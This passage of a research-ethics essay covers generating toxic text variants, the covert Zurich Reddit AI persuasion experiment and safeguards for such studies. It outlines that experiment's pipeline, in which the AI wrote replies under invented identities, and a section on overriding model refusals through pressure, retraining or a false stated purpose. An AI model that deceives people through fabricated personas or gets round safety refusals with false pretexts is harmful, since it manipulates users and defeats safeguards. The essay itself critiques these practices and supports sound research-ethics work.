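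The researchers used 34 accounts. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* puts the number of comments at 1,783. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, describe how the system produced them:

1. It used one of three approaches. A generic reply drew only on the post. A personalised reply also drew on the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from their posting history. For the third approach, the researchers trained GPT-4o on comments that had won deltas.
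2. It wrote 16 candidate replies to each post.
3. A language model judged the candidates against each other in a tournament.
4. The winning reply appeared on Reddit after a random delay.

This is close to how someone could misuse ValueScope, with an approval predictor in place of the tournament.

Several accounts invented identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers say they checked every comment by hand to make sure it wasn't harmful. By their measure, the experiment worked. The personalised replies succeeded 18% of the time, according to The Decoder, and users didn't notice that a machine had written them. The comments received more than 20,000 upvotes, according to a 404 Media report that Administrata reposted as *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*. ValueScope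 lacks real votes like these on machine-written comments.

Nobody had consented to the experiment. The researchers told the moderators about it on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the community on 26 April. Their announcement, *META* (2025), available in the AI Incident Database, quotes the researchers as saying that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the subreddit's rule against undisclosed AI comments.

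The moderators disagreed, saying that they would have refused permission, that members don't visit the subreddit "to be experimented upon", and that the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without asking the ethics commission again. They filed a complaint and asked the university to apologise and to advise against publication. They didn't oppose all research, and pointed out that OpenAI had tested the persuasiveness of its models on a downloaded copy of the subreddit, without involving anyone who hadn't agreed.

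Reddit banned the accounts. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the company said it would make formal legal demands of the researchers.

The university's ethics commission first told the moderators that it had formally warned the principal investigator, but that suppressing the project would be disproportionate because it had yielded important insights at minimal risk. Within days, the university said that the results would not be published and that it was investigating, as 404 Media reported in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

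It later said that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and that the researchers were responsible. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the ethics committee had looked at the plan in April 2024, called it "exceptionally challenging", and advised the team to inform participants as much as possible and follow Reddit's rules. The researchers, who have remained anonymous, eventually offered a "full and deeply felt apology".

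The university promised stricter reviews and said it would coordinate with communities before future experiments. In mid-2025, Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned about user profiling but had not opened a formal investigation. Neither the commissioner nor Reddit appears to have announced an outcome by late 2026.

With Reddit's permission, the moderators released an archive of the comments, and two other researchers, Jaidka and Ahmed, analysed 1,532 of them with the help of a language model. About 43% claimed a personal identity, such as a profession or an experience of trauma, and 65% appealed to first-hand experience that no model could have had. These false claims are a scientific problem as well as an ethical one, because the success rates combine the effect of good arguments with the effect of lies about who was making them.

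### How strong was the case for it?

The researchers' best argument, which later evidence supports, was that people behave differently when they know they are in a study. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment with 3,160 participants. Kalla gave some of them a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single openly persuasive conversation.

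An artificial test can therefore be badly misleading, but Kalla achieved greater realism with a custom-built chatbot, without entering anyone's community. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, also relied on recruited participants, analysing 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. These experiments don't reproduce a subreddit, but they make it harder to claim that deceiving its members was the only way to learn about AI persuasion.

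Many critics thought the harm was obvious. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called the Reddit experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Sarah Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, worried that members would no longer trust that they were arguing with people. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias call the experiment unethical in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, but they defend online experiments that researchers conduct openly and responsibly.

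The bioethicist Samia Hurst sets out when research without prior consent can be acceptable, in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025):

- The risks are no greater than those of daily life.
- No other method would answer the question.
- The knowledge is valuable enough.
- Researchers tell participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data.
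- In a community, the people responsible for it agree beforehand.

Hurst thinks that posing as a trauma therapist probably broke the first condition, but admits that an ethics committee might not have foreseen this. A committee could foresee that toxic variants would break it, because Hurst gives humiliation as an example of a risk to participants, and a live test of toxicity would consist of humiliating someone.

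Many people would also be exposed to abuse. If researchers posted 200 toxic variants in each of 13 communities, and 300 people saw each one, that would be 780,000 exposures. The results might also be unreliable, because moderators would delete many of the comments before people had voted, and some of the votes might not come from people. Reddit asks users to prove they are human only when it suspects they aren't, and upvotes sell for about two cents each, according to Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026).

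### Asking members to rate variants

Between predicting reactions and provoking them, there is a third option: researchers can ask members to judge the variants.

| | Offline prediction | Live posting | Consenting raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose reaction it measures | Nobody's directly | Members who happen to see the comment | Members who volunteer |
| Who reads the abuse | A few annotators | The target and any passing reader | People who agreed to |
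| Main weakness | The predictor may be wrong | It harms people without their consent | Volunteers may be untypical or act differently |

Researchers would recruit members of a community, warn them about the content, show them pairs of comments, and ask how other members would feel about each. Participants could skip any item, and the researchers would explain everything afterwards.

Comparable studies already warn participants or obtain their consent. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), participants read examples of manipulative chatbot behaviour after a warning that they might feel uneasy. They could skip any example, but none did. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) warned participants that information in the study might be inaccurate and corrected the false claims before participants left. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using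 Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) obtained consent but revealed only afterwards that participants had been talking to a language model. Consent can therefore be compatible with withholding some details, provided that people know they are in a study and what kind of content to expect.

Reading toxic text can harm participants even if they consented to it. Sen and colleagues discuss an experiment by Clifford and Sullivan in which answering survey questions about conspiracy theories raised belief in them by 3%. The effect mostly disappeared when the questions also offered an ordinary explanation. Similarly, a community member who reads 50 insults in the style of r/askscience may come to think that such comments are common there. Researchers should therefore explain that a machine wrote the insults for the study, and could check a few weeks later whether participants' impressions of the community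 have changed.

With this approach, researchers could also avoid turning people's comments into abuse without their consent. The ratings need only a few hundred pairs, so volunteers could donate their own comments or write new ones, and researchers could invent the posts that the comments answer.

Asking volunteers to rate toxic comments has two main weaknesses. People who have suffered the most from abuse may be the least willing to read more of it, so the ratings could make a community look more tolerant than it is. Volunteers may also express more disapproval than they would show with their votes, because they know researchers are watching. These errors push in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

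Moderators should have a say as well. In the workshops run by Zent and colleagues, communities often relied on a few "guardians" to protect them from harmful research. But moderators can't consent for each member. They also have their own interests, and those who run an abusive forum might refuse a study to avoid embarrassment. Sen and colleagues treat approval from a community's representatives as one protection among several, to be used alongside individual consent where possible. Individual consent is usually possible for a study that measures reactions to abuse, because the study needs only a few hundred willing readers.

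## What safeguards do researchers apply, and what do they disclose?

Most advice on handling harmful text assumes that the text already exists. *Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research* (Kirk, Birhane and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between harmful text that researchers look for, such as hate speech for training a detector, and text they come across by accident. Toxic variants are a special case because they don't exist until researchers ask for them, so researchers can decide how much to produce, how severe it should be and whom it may target before anyone reads it.

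### Review before any text exists

The best time for an outsider to question a study's plan is before a model has written anything, but there may be nobody responsible for doing so. University review boards often have no authority over studies of archived public posts. Park and colleagues mention no review board in their ethics statement or in their description of the annotation.

Conferences have their own ethics reviews, but these take place after the researchers have finished the work. Many papers on language models go through ACL Rolling Review (ARR), a shared reviewing system of the Association for Computational Linguistics. *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* (Alikhani and Prabhakaran, 2024) explains when its reviewers should request an in-depth ethics review. A review may be justified if annotators have to read potentially traumatizing material, such as hate speech. It is not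 justified just because a paper covers a sensitive topic, uses human annotators, or omits the optional ethics section.

A study that generated toxic comments without asking anyone to read them would not meet the annotation criterion, however many it generated. Reviewers could still object to possible misuse, which ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* list as an example of an ethical issue. The guidelines also tell reviewers to apply the ACL's code of ethics instead of national laws, because authors work in many countries.

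Authors must also complete the Responsible NLP Research checklist from ACL Rolling Review. It covers the risks of the work, the terms attached to the data, offensive content, how annotators were recruited and paid, and whether they consented. Authors who answer "yes" to a question say where the information is, and those who answer "no" give a reason. A justified "no" doesn't count against the paper.

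The question about risk distinguishes harm from a technology that works as intended, one that gives wrong results, and one that somebody misuses. With ValueScope, accurate results could give a community a bad reputation, wrong results could lead a moderator to relax a rule by mistake, and a harasser could use the approval predictor to choose an insult. Park and colleagues' ethics statement deals with the toxic text itself and doesn't discuss any of these three risks.

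Since 2025, EMNLP, a major conference on language processing, has published the completed checklist as an appendix to each accepted paper, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). ValueScope was published in 2024, before this rule took effect. Publishing the checklists makes vague answers easier to notice, although authors can still leave questions blank.

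The checklist includes a question about how many examples a dataset contains, but none about how many requests the model refused or how many texts the filters removed. Researchers could therefore answer every question fully without disclosing that most of their very toxic variants were missing.

### Platform and model terms

Researchers who study Reddit need to know which terms cover their data. In April 2023, Reddit restricted access to its API, which programs use to request posts and comments. Lofgren (2024), a member of the US Congress, wrote to the company that the change was aimed at large AI companies but had also limited researchers, despite Reddit's promise to keep access free for them.

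Li and colleagues used a collection from January 2023, which they describe as the last publicly available licensed Reddit dataset. Park and colleagues used comments from 2019 to 2023 from an archive on Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site for research data. In its checklist, the ACL asks authors to state the licence or terms for such data and, if they lack consent, to make a legal case for using it.

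Under Reddit's *Responsible Builder Policy*, academic researchers may not keep copies of data longer than their immediate project requires. They must also rerun their queries on the latest export so that their findings account for comments deleted since. It is unclear how these rules apply to toxic variants. If someone deletes a comment about their illness after a model has turned it into an insult, the variant may still contain the comment's most personal details. The safest approach is to delete the variant too.

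The same section of the policy covers university researchers and participants in Reddit's research programme who have access for non-commercial purposes. The non-commercial restriction could limit the practical use of the results. Park and colleagues suggest that platform developers could use ValueScope to improve how they recommend communities. But under the ACL checklist, material derived from research data shouldn't leave research settings. An approval predictor trained on Reddit comments is derived from them, so a team with research-only access couldn't simply give its predictor to a company.

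Reddit is also developing more controlled access to its data. OpenMined's *Announcing our Partnership with Reddit to Expand Privacy-Preserving Researcher Access* describes infrastructure for analysing Reddit data while protecting users' privacy. OpenMined's *Reddit for Researchers Beta Program Is Growing* lists the detection of AI-generated content and the health of online communities among the topics under study. Such a system could make leaks less likely, but a study like ValueScope needs to pass comments to a language model and store its rewrites, which the system might not allow.

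Searches through Reddit's official API are also hard to reproduce. NetLab UFRJ's *Reddit*, an assessment of the platform's transparency, found that the same search returned different numbers of posts depending on how the results were sorted. The API also has no filter for custom date ranges. A second team would therefore struggle to recreate a sample of seed comments by searching, and would need a list of the exact comments.

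The language model also has terms of use. Developers commonly forbid people from using their models to harass or abuse others. Whether this covers an insult that nobody receives is open to interpretation, and some developers may make exceptions for research while others don't. Downloaded models usually come with a licence too, so running one on your own computer doesn't avoid the problem. Researchers should ask the developer if the wording is unclear. They should also record which version of the terms applied when they generated the text, since terms change.

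### Limiting and storing the text

Kirk and colleagues recommend writing and testing code with dummy data, and using harmful text only when the work requires it. Researchers could easily do this with toxic variants by developing the whole procedure, including the filters and the scoring, with neutral and supportive rewrites, and requesting toxic ones only when everything else works. Otherwise, every programming error could require them to generate thousands of insults again.

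Researchers can limit both the severity and the number of the toxic comments they generate. For example, they could exclude seed comments about illness, abuse or suicide, forbid slurs and threats, and generate only as many variants as their margin of error requires. The exclusions would narrow the results, since people may react most strongly to insults about sensitive subjects. Researchers should state these exclusions alongside the results.

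The ACL checklist suggests storing information about authors separately from the text and asks researchers to explain their standards for personal data. In a study of toxic variants, one encrypted file could hold the rewrites, labeled with random numbers, and another could link those numbers to the original comments. Someone who obtained only the first file would have the insults but no list of the people whose comments they were based on. This protection is incomplete, because a search for a distinctive phrase may still find the original.

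### Protecting the people who read it

Kirk and colleagues divide the care of people who work with harmful text into five steps:

- **Brief:** explain the purpose and the likely risks before work starts.
- **Check in:** talk regularly, and offer both anonymous and individual ways to give feedback.
- **Limit:** reduce the amount of harmful text that each person sees.
- **Support:** provide counselling, or at least direct people to services that offer it.
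- **Debrief:** discuss afterwards what happened and what the research is likely to achieve.

Sharing the work among more annotators is a simple way to limit each one's exposure. If 600 toxic comments each need three judgments, three annotators would each read all 600, but six would each read only 300. Masking offensive words would also help, but it could distort the measurement because a comment may seem less toxic with its slur hidden.

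The graduate students who compared real comments for ValueScope's toxicity scale were unpaid volunteers. Each made 2,250 judgments across five aspects of style, which would take almost 19 hours at 30 seconds per judgment. Park and colleagues obtained the students' consent to use the annotations for evaluating AI models.

Consent to reading abuse is separate from consent to the use of the annotations. Annotators also need to know roughly how much toxic text they will see and that they can stop, and Park and colleagues don't describe telling them either of these things. Students may find it hard to turn down a request from a senior colleague, so anonymous feedback would be especially useful. In its checklist, the ACL asks authors to publish their instructions, including any warnings, and to discuss whether the pay was adequate. Nineteen hours is a lot of unpaid work, though volunteering isn't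 necessarily exploitation.

Some researchers avoid exposing people to toxic text by having a model judge it. Pletenev and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to compare the output of their detoxification models side by side, but present the results under the heading "Human Evaluation". The heading is misleading, even though their text explains that GPT-4.1 was the judge, because a model's preferences can't show how people would react.

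### Warnings and examples in the paper

Kirk and colleagues recommend that papers carry a content warning at least a page before the first harmful example. They acknowledge evidence that warnings can make some people's reactions worse, but think the benefits probably outweigh this. They also advise authors to use few examples, to make clear that the words are not their own, and to replace slurs and group names with placeholders, as in "That [IDENTITY] is a [SLUR]", which shows how an insult works without aiming it at anyone.

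Kirk and colleagues turned this advice into a checklist called HarmCheck, which they want to start a discussion rather than become a compliance form. Authors who use it write short statements about how they protected people, warned readers, set harmful examples apart from their own words, corrected any false claims and treated the people in the data with respect. The checklist focuses on text that researchers collect, so authors who generate toxic variants would also need to report how much they produced and what happened to it.

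Researchers may need protection too. One lead author received a wave of misogynistic abuse on Twitter over a paper on gender bias. Others who wrote a paper on online misogyny had their personal information published and faced complaints to their funders. Researchers who report that a named community enjoys insults could face similar attacks. Kirk and colleagues suggest warning the university's press and legal offices in advance, removing personal contact details from the web and being selective about interviews.

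### How four projects compare

The table compares what four groups of researchers published about their projects.

| Project | Warnings and examples | What others can obtain | Risks the researchers discuss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueScope (Park and colleagues) | No opening warning; some unmasked profanity | Prompts and comment IDs, but no variants | Production of toxic text |
| Toxic rewrites for detoxification (Pletenev and colleagues) | Opening warning; masked insults | Code for generation and evaluation | Misuse of methods for bypassing refusals |
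| PrefPalette (Li and colleagues) | No opening warning; a mildly hostile example | Code, and five variants of one real comment with its ID | Manipulation, echo chambers and over-interpretation |
| *ToxiLab* | Opening warning; a few insults as examples | Controlled access to the retrained models | Misuse of models that can write toxic text |

None of the four groups follows all of the advice. For example, Pletenev and colleagues include a warning, but it appears on the same page as their first masked insults. Masking words with asterisks softens them but leaves them easy to recognise.

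Li and colleagues discuss several risks of predicting preferences, including that someone could use the predictions to manipulate people. But they don't mention in their ethics statement that they generated hostile versions of real comments. They produced 136,000 variants at the two lowest levels of supportiveness alone (680 communities × 100 comments × 2 levels). If the published example is typical, most were probably more irritable than abusive. Even so, the researchers should have shown readers that they had considered the issue.

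The example raises a privacy problem because Li and colleagues print the comment's ID and explain that readers can use it to find the original comment and post. Anyone can therefore link the hostile rewrite to the original comment, and possibly to the person who wrote that comment. An invented comment would have illustrated the method equally well.

### Withholding the text but publishing the recipe

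Park and colleagues keep their toxic variants private and release only the IDs of the comments they used, so other researchers have to look up the comments in the public archive. This avoids republishing people's words, but the archive can still contain comments that their authors have since deleted from Reddit.

Withholding the variants prevents people from copying them and keeps them out of the data that companies collect to train later models. It does less to prevent deliberate misuse, because a determined person could produce similar text using the prompts in the paper, the archived comments and the language model, which anyone can download.

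Other researchers can't check the original variants. If they repeated the procedure, the model would probably produce different wording, so they still couldn't tell whether ValueScope's filters had kept softened insults or removed good variants. The current arrangement therefore makes the results much harder to check and offers only modest protection against misuse.

There are several ways to make a better trade-off:

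- **Statistics for each level.** Researchers can publish how many variants the model refused, how many each filter removed and how toxic the rest were. This exposes nobody to abuse, so there is little reason to withhold it.
- **A small sample.** With 200 randomly chosen variants at one level, outsiders could estimate the share that changed the seed's meaning to within about 7 percentage points. They don't need hundreds of thousands.
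- **Gated access.** Applicants explain their purpose and agree not to share the text. This allows thorough checks, but somebody has to assess the applications for years, and nobody can recall a file once it has leaked.

A sample is convincing only if the researchers can't choose the variants that make their method look good. One solution is to publish a cryptographic hash of the full file, a short code that would change if anyone altered the text. An outsider then picks row numbers at random, and an independent person with access to the file confirms that the sampled texts match those rows.

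For most studies, statistics for each toxicity level and a restricted-access sample would probably be enough. Restricted access to the full dataset makes more sense when other researchers want to test a new filter or approval predictor on exactly the same text. Public release is hardest to justify for the most toxic variants, especially when they are based on identifiable comments.

The risk of releasing a dataset also depends on whether models wrote the toxic versions or the polite ones. *SynthDetoxM* released its dataset openly, but its toxic comments came from existing collections and models wrote only the polite versions. The release made those toxic comments easier to find in one place but added no new ones.

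Researchers also need to decide who can use their models. In *ToxiLab*, Hui and colleagues restricted access to models they had retrained to write toxic text. Unlike a dataset, which contains a fixed number of insults, a retrained model can produce new ones about any person or group. Researchers who withhold toxic variants should also consider restricting the approval predictor, since harassers could misuse it too.

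### Is it acceptable to override a refusal?

Researchers have a reasonable case for overriding a model's refusals to write insults. These refusals mainly protect the people who might receive the insults, and in a private study nobody receives them. Refusals are also inconsistent, and the missing toxic versions could bias the results.

If a developer's terms forbid bypassing its safeguards, researchers who do so breach those terms, even with good intentions. Publishing a method that works also helps people with worse intentions. Pletenev and colleagues acknowledge that others could misuse their approach, but they released their generation code, which makes the experiment easier to repeat and to misuse.

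Researchers can override a model's refusal by pressing it to comply, which affects only that request. If they retrain the model instead, they create a lasting tool that no longer refuses, so they need stricter control over who can use it.

In ValueScope's published request, Park and colleagues give the model a reassuring purpose for the text that differs from the one in their ethics statement, which is to calculate overall results. This is a problem because the model's safeguards treat some purposes as more acceptable than others, and a false purpose defeats them. It deceived no participant, though, and a false statement to a language model is not the same as lying to a person. It also sets a poor example, because a stated purpose offers no protection if researchers may invent one whenever the real one doesn't work.

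Researchers have more honest options than overriding a model's refusals. They can describe the study truthfully and accept any remaining refusals, ask the developer for permission, or choose a model whose terms allow the work. They can also start with toxic comments by real people and ask for civil versions, which models refuse less often. If they still override refusals, they should say so, explain why the alternatives were inadequate, and report how many variants they gained. They don't need to publish the exact technique, which reviewers could examine in confidence.

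### What a paper should report

The existing checklists cover consent, pay, licences and warnings fairly well. A paper that uses toxic variants should also report:

- who reviewed the plan, and whether they did so before the researchers generated any text
- which model wrote the variants, the date, and which version of its terms applied
- how the researchers dealt with refusals, and whether the purpose they gave the model was true
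- how many variants they requested at each level, and which subjects or kinds of insult they excluded
- how many variants the model refused and how many each filter removed, for every level and community
- how toxic the remaining variants were, according to people as well as the toxicity scorer
- how many toxic texts each annotator read, with what warning, pay and support
- where the text is, who can see it and when the researchers will delete it

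The refusal and filter figures would fit in a small table. This one uses invented numbers for a single community, with 10,000 requests at each of three levels:

| | Neutral | Somewhat toxic | Very toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Refused by the model | 50 | 800 | 3,000 |
| Removed as copies or for stray phrases | 700 | 200 | 100 |
| Removed for low fluency | 150 | 200 | 300 |
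| Removed for changed meaning | 1,100 | 1,800 | 2,600 |
| Kept | 8,000 | 7,000 | 4,000 |
| Kept and rated at the requested level | 7,200 | 4,900 | 1,200 |

Overall, 63% of the variants survived, but only 12% of the very toxic requests produced a usable comment that was actually very toxic. The rows help identify why. If the model refused many requests, researchers could try another model, whereas many changes of meaning would suggest that the comments can't become that toxic and still make the same point. The last row requires ratings on the five-level scale, which people could provide for a random sample. For the other figures, researchers only need to count what the model and the filters have already done, and publishing these figures wouldn't reveal any insults.
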